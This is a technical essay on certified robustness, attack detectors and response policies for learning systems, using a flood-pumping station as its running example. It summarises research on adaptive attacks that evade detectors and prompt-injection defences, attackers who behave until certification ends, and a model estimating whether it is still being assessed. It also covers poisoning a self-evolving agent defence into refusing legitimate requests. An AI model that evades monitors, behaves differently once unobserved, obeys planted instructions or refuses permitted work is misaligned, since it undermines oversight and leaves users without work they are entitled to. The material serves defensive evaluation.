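*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) shares four of MuCD's five authors and warns that a certificate shows how far an input is from one that would change the model's decision. It doesn't show that the decision is right or that the input is genuine. If an attacker has already pushed the input well into the wrong region, the wrong decision is certified too. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would be certified on all of them, and so would a station policy that always ran the pump at full speed.

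What a certificate guarantees also depends on how it measures the size of a change. A smoothing certificate for an image limits the combined change to all pixels, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared changes. An 84 × 84 Atari frame has 7,056 pixels, so with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a certificate of size 1 covers an equal change to every pixel only up to 1/84, or about 3 of 255 brightness levels. Rotating the image slightly could easily exceed that limit, although a person would hardly notice.

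Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security" if users take them for complete protection and drop other measures. They also advise operators to keep certificates private, because attackers can use them to guide their search for successful attacks. Their criticism seems fair for certificates used alone. A proved limit is still useful if something else, such as a detector, gives the operator reason to believe that the attacker will stay within it.

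### Using a detector to cap the budget

Certificates and detectors tend to fail against different attacks:

| Attack | Certificate | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Small and brief | Usually within the budget | Often has too little evidence |
| Large and crude | Beyond the budget | Raises an alarm quickly |
| Small but lasting for months | Budget runs out | Needs a trusted reference |
| Illusory, with large changes | Beyond the budget | Needs information the attacker doesn't control |

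Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend smoothing for small changes and detection for changes that leave clear statistical evidence. Neither protects against an illusory attack with large changes. A trusted measurement can provide much of the missing protection, because it limits the false readings even when they closely resemble normal ones.

At the station, the hourly chi-squared test for replayed recordings raises an alarm when the squared gaps between the readings and the expected level add up to more than 88 cm². If the expected level is exact, readings that pass the test have a total error B of at most √88, or 9.4 cm. This limit holds even if the attacker knows the test. With 10 cm of added noise and *p* at 99%, smoothing then guarantees a 92% chance of no overflow during that hour. Without the test, an attacker could subtract 20 cm from every reading for an hour, which would raise B to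 about 155 cm and reduce the guaranteed chance to practically zero.

The combination requires the operator to discard the reading after an alarm and control the pump without that sensor. It also requires an accurate expected level, since a 1 cm error in the flow meters' estimate would reduce the guarantee to 73%. The budget still adds up over time, so the guarantee falls to 76% for a three-hour storm and about 1% for a whole day.

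A similar combination works for training data. Suppose the operator assigns each day's log to one of 50 parts by date and trains one policy on each part, and the policies vote 34 to 16. The attacker has to falsify readings on at least nine days to change the action. If workers read the wall gauge at random times, once a day on average, nine full days of noticeably false readings would escape every check only about once in 8,000 attempts. An attacker who falsified one hour on each of the nine days would escape 69% of the time. One false hour would probably do much less harm to a policy than a false day, but the voting certificate is calculated as if either could change the policy's vote.

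Online learners need a cap on total corruption. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) lets the operator choose a tolerance threshold in advance. Its guarantee holds if the true corruption stays below the threshold, but a higher threshold reduces performance. An operator with a good detector can choose a lower threshold.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the detector in its proof by restricting the attacker to an allowed set of records, such as those that pass an outlier test. The attacker watches the learner and chooses each poisoned record in response. Each record has a fixed probability of being poisoned. The proof gives a certificate, which is an upper bound on the average harm over the long run, and the operator can use it to choose settings such as the learning rate.

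They worked this out for only two simple problems, linear classifiers and estimating an average. The second resembles estimating the station's baseline, the usual gap between the sensor and the flow meters. If a fifth of the readings are false and the filter accepts errors of up to 20 cm, the attacker can shift the long-run average by 0.2 × 20 = 4 cm. A filter that rejects anything more than 3 cm from the original baseline reduces this to 0.6 cm. If the filter follows the learned average instead, slow poisoning becomes possible and the certificate no longer applies.

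## Testing a detector and acting on its alarms

A guarantee that relies on a detector to limit the size of an attack holds only while the detector works. Operators usually test the detector by running it on recorded attacks and counting how many it catches. That count doesn't measure how much damage is done before each alarm, how the detector reacts to harmless changes, or how an attacker who knows about the detector would adapt.

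### Harm before the alarm

Two detectors can have the same false-alarm rate and catch the same attacks, yet let through very different amounts of damage. Take the station's two CUSUM tests that each raise a false alarm every 98 days, and suppose that each centimetre of error in the level reading wastes one point of reward a minute. The average damage before the alarm is the error times the average delay:

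| Error in the reading | CUSUM, slack 0.5 | CUSUM, slack 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 cm | 517 points | 59 points |
| 1 cm | 20 points | 38 points |
| 2 cm | 14 points | 36 points |

An attacker who knows the first test would choose the smallest error and cause 517 points of damage. Under the second test, the most damage any of these errors causes is 59 points, which is another reason to prefer the smaller slack. If the agent retrains on its log, the report should also give the number of false rows recorded before the alarm.

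The average detection delay has to include misses. Mittag and colleagues treat a run without an alarm as if the alarm had come at the last step, so a detector can't shorten its average delay by missing the hard cases. Evaluations also need to report results separately for each type of attack or fault. In their July benchmark, the best of eight detectors reached an AUROC of 0.999 for sensor noise but only 0.64 for a fault that changed the lander's motion only when its main engine fired. No detector was best on all nine faults.

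### Unseen attacks and harmless change

A detector can do well in a test by learning how the test data were made. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic records of language-model agents using tools. They then tested the detectors on AgentDojo, in which agents do simulated office, travel and banking tasks. One detector that used the full text of each record had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo. It had learned, among other things, that the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training records and only 5% of the attacked ones.

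None of the five detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, although the same designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's goal and was trained on neither set, scored 0.930.

Even within AgentDrift, new tools can set off false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding a random fifth of the names during training kept the rate at 7% or below, because the detector had learned to handle unknown names. An operator can run the same test before installing a new tool or, at the station, a new pump.

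The choice of harmless test data matters as much. Another of their detectors flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. A test at the station should include storms, sensor cleaning and pump repairs, with a separate false-alarm rate for each, because a detector that has run only in dry weather may raise its first false alarms during a flood.

### Attackers who know the detector

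The standard lesson about adaptive attackers comes from image classifiers. By 2017, researchers had found it so hard to classify maliciously altered images correctly that many were trying to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors and defeated all of them. Six were much weaker than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there.

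For an attacker who does know, they used a search that minimizes

(size of the change)² + *c* × loss,

where the loss is low only if the classifier gives the wrong answer and the detector also passes the image. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two goals. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. Once the search included the detector, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the image had to be only 10% larger.

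The detector that held up best ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, because the attack's loss function suited this detector badly. When they switched to a loss function that averaged over many random versions of the classifier, 98% of attacks succeeded. Colour photographs needed changes about five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them. If the researchers had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly secure.

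Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed why claims of strong detection deserve suspicion. Suppose a detector handles every change up to size ε, meaning that it either flags the altered input or classifies it correctly, and that it classifies the unaltered input correctly. Someone could use it to build a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 and never needs to flag anything:

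1. Run the detector on the input. If it raises no alarm, use its answer.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all inputs within ε/2 of this one for any that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that one.

The search always finds something, because the original input is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most ε from the original, so the detector's answer for it must be correct. At the station, a detector that handled every reading up to 20 cm off would imply a controller that acts correctly on readings 10 cm off without an alarm.

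The search in step 2 would usually take far too long to run, so the method is useful for checking claims about detectors but impractical for building classifiers. In 2021, the best classifiers withstood changes of 4 brightness levels out of 255 on about 79% of small photographs. A paper that claimed 90% for a detector at 8 levels therefore implied a classifier much more robust than any known. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published detectors implied such a breakthrough, and none of their papers mentioned this. A trusted second measurement avoids this difficulty only by making both detection and classification easier, since a controller could use it too.

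### How defences have fared since 2025

Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), the best-known recent evaluation, which deals with language models. It covers 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the defences were detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe. An automated search that used each detector's score as feedback evaded three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

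The attacker in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) had much less to work with. It learned only how often its planted text had worked, and it had six rounds to improve that text. The table gives attack success rates from both studies. The agent in the *AutoDojo* tests was GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | about 1% | above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
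| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Filters out suspicious text | 13% | 33% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent to planned tool calls | 3% | 6% | Ma and colleagues |

PIGuard's failure rates of 28% and 71% were measured on different agents against very different attackers, so neither is its true failure rate. The 0% success rate of fixed attacks was a poor guide to either figure. PIGuard also did worse when users let outside text specify more of the task. Attacks succeeded in 54% of tasks such as working through an online to-do list, compared with 17% of tasks in which the user specified everything.

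Defences that restrict what an agent may do held up better, because rewording the planted text doesn't change the restriction. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues more generally for checks on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where text came from. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary program code that checked the model's output let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

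Defences often reduce the amount of useful work an agent completes. In Ma's tests, two of the filters reduced agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, while two of the restrictive defences, Progent and ROPE, lowered it by at most 7 percentage points. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for reporting these losses alongside attack success and how often the system asks a person for approval. In this protocol, the attacker knows the defence's rules.

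A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack could have worked. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence against an automated attacker, but in most set-ups the attacker never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper rightly does not count this as robustness. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that no successful attack evaded its audit for poisoned models, but only two of the 12 attacks still worked after the attacker tried to hide them. That is too few to show that the audit would catch a better attack. A tester should first confirm that an attack works with the detector switched off, then give the attacker the detector's score, a generous budget and, if possible, the help of skilled people. On a subset of Nasr's tests, human attackers succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

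### Attackers who wait for the test to end

A test covers only the period in which it is run, so an attacker can gain by waiting. Singh (2026) calculates how much in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. An evaluator runs a system through a series of trials and records whether each ends in a failure, such as two robots receiving commands that bring them too close together. Before starting, the evaluator registers a reference failure rate *p*₀, a higher rate *q* to rule out, and a tolerated error β. Each good trial adds ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *q*)] to a running total, and each failure subtracts ln(*q*/*p*₀). The evaluator certifies the system when the total reaches ln(1/β).

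One experiment used 22.5% for *p*₀, 88% for *q* and 0.625% for β. A good trial then adds 1.87, a failure subtracts 1.36, and the total has to reach 5.08, so three good trials in a row are enough to pass. A system that fails at least 88% of the time throughout the assessment has at most a 0.625% chance of passing, but this limit doesn't apply to lower failure rates. A system that fails 55% of the time will eventually pass if the evaluator keeps going, since its total rises by about 0.09 per trial on average. Singh describes the settings as diagnostic, not as a proposed safety standard. Stricter settings can require many more trials, with an average of about 23,000 to rule out a failure rate just one percentage point above a reference of 45%.

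Even the strictest test can't constrain an attacker who leaves the system completely alone until it has its certificate. Suppose the certificate allows H further trials without inspection, the failure rate is *v* under attack and *p* otherwise, and an unattacked system passes with probability at least 1 − γ. The attacker can then cause at least

H(*v* − *p*)(1 − γ)

extra failures on average. With 40 trials, rates of 90% and 22.5%, and a 95% chance of passing, that is about 26. Changing the test doesn't help if clean systems still pass as often.

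In a simulated robot task, an attacker who waited in this way caused failures in 34 of the 36 trials after the certificate was issued. Keeping the certificate secret only partly solves this problem, because an attacker may still be able to infer when the assessment has ended. In one test, a language model received unreliable hints about whether the assessment was still running. Its average estimate of the probability that the assessment had ended was 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards.

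It does help to keep monitoring and be able to withdraw the certificate. Singh's monitor compares the failures so far with a range of possible higher rates and stops the system permanently when the combined evidence is strong enough. Failures above the reference rate then grow roughly with the square root of H instead of in proportion to it, whatever the attacker does. In a live test, violations fell from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and its current value. The monitor raised no alarm in 48 runs without an attack.

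However, the stopped systems carried out only 12.2 tasks on average. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, that many tasks would have produced 6.1 violations, so most of the improvement came from stopping. The monitor also needs a trustworthy record of failures. At the station, that means continuing to read the wall gauge after the detector has passed its tests, because an attacker can falsify the log.

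### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacked episodes and raises a false alarm in 1% of clean ones, and one episode in 10,000 is attacked. A million episodes then include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99. The other 999,900 episodes produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about one in 100, are real.

A second check of the same quality, applied only to the episodes that raised an alarm, changes this a great deal if its errors are independent of the first detector's. It confirms 98 of the 99 real alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about half of the confirmed alarms are real:

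| Attacked episodes | First alarms that are real | Confirmed alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% |

It is hard to make the two checks independent. If both rely on the station's flow meters, a faulty meter can set off both. If half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, 98 of the roughly 5,100 remaining alarms, or 2%, are real. Reading the wall gauge is a better second check because it has little in common with the first.

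Published tests tend to hide how many of a detector's alarms would be false when attacks are rare, because attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test data in the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited. One of their own detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If half the sessions are attacked, 80% of its alarms are real. If 2% are attacked, fewer than 8% of its alarms are real, or about 12 false alarms for each real one.

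A detector's alarm rate also depends on whether alarms are counted per call or per episode. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which monitors an agent's individual tool calls, a threshold meant to flag 5% of calls flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes. That may be tolerable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but not if each flag shuts down the agent. For shutdowns, the paper also considers acting only when two different detectors flag the same call.

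Operators rarely know the true attack rate, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting results for a range of plausible rates. It also points out that checking only high-value decisions, such as large bank transfers, can raise the share of alarms that are real.

### Choosing a response

How sure an operator needs to be that an alarm is real depends on how much harm the response does if the alarm is false. If one alarm in 100 is real, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the response prevents more than 99 times as much harm when the alarm is real as it causes when the alarm is false. If half of the alarms are real, the response only has to prevent more harm when the alarm is real than it causes when the alarm is false.

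| Response | When it helps | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the observation | A few readings are false | The agent acts on an estimate that gets worse the longer it is used |
| Fall back to a safe policy | The agent may act harmfully now | Lower performance until someone clears the alarm |
| Freeze learning | False data may enter the next policy | The policy becomes outdated |
| Quarantine data | Some records are suspect | The next policy may lack rare, useful experience |
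| Roll back | The current policy may have learned from false data | Everything learned since the saved version is lost |
| Retrain | No earlier version is clean or good enough | Computing, screening and testing, with an old policy in the meantime |

With the station's earlier figures, freezing learning for a day costs about $29 and could prevent $50,000 of harm. That is far more than 99 times the cost, so freezing is worthwhile after the first alarm. If a rollback costs $5,000 in staff time and lost improvements, it would have to prevent $495,000 of harm to be worthwhile after a first alarm, but only $5,000 after a confirmed one. The operator should freeze learning immediately, send someone to read the gauge, and roll back only if the gauge disagrees with the sensor.

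The safe policy must not depend on the suspect sensor. At the station, it could use a float switch to start the pump at a fixed height. The pump would use more electricity under the switch than under the agent, but an attacker could not affect the switch through the sensor's cable.

A rollback requires a version saved before the attack, so the detection delay determines how many versions to keep. The slow poisoning described earlier set off the alarm in the eighth week. An operator with only four weekly copies of the policy would have no clean one to restore. For a language-model agent, a rollback must also restore the stored memory.

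### When the response is the target

An attacker can exploit any automatic response by deliberately triggering it, which doesn't require evading the detector. Someone who wants the station to waste electricity could send one absurd reading a day, and the detector would switch the pump to the float each time. Requiring an independent check before the more expensive responses removes much of the incentive to do this.

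Defences that learn from attacks are open to a subtler form of manipulation. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a defence that reviews each episode and, if it decides the agent did something harmful, writes a rule to prevent it in future. They hid an instruction in text that an agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private chat channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly recognized the harm. But SED often wrote too broad a rule, treating adding people to channels as dangerous in itself.

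Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, over ten runs. After one poisoned episode, it completed 18, and every run included at least one wrongful refusal. It still did unrelated tasks perfectly and blocked all 60 attempted injections, so an operator who measured only attack success would have concluded that the defence was working flawlessly. The rule stayed in memory during later harmless use, although success on legitimate requests recovered to about 60–65%.

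The attack works only if the agent first follows the planted instruction. Two of the five models tested did, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted, so SED had nothing to learn from in their cases. The experiments cover one defence and mainly one kind of request. More direct attempts to corrupt SED failed, including forged records of harm, which fooled its reviewer in none of ten cases. But even without an attacker, the reviewer sometimes judged legitimate actions, such as adding an internal colleague, to be harmful, and those mistakes could produce restrictive rules in the same way.

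Noor and Jiang tried two remedies in a separate set of runs where the poisoned agent completed 52% of legitimate requests. Showing SED a similar but harmless example when it wrote the rule raised this to 82%. The other remedy checked each new rule for missing limits and tried it on eight invented legitimate requests, then had SED narrow any that were too broad, which raised the figure to 88%. On a second model, the harmless example helped more than the check. No injections got through with either remedy, but the agent did not fully recover its performance.

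In some of the remaining failures, the rule was correctly limited, but the agent still refused legitimate requests that resembled the attack. Checking a rule's wording would not catch this, so the operator should also run the agent with the new rule on ordinary requests before the rule takes effect, and count how many the agent still completes.
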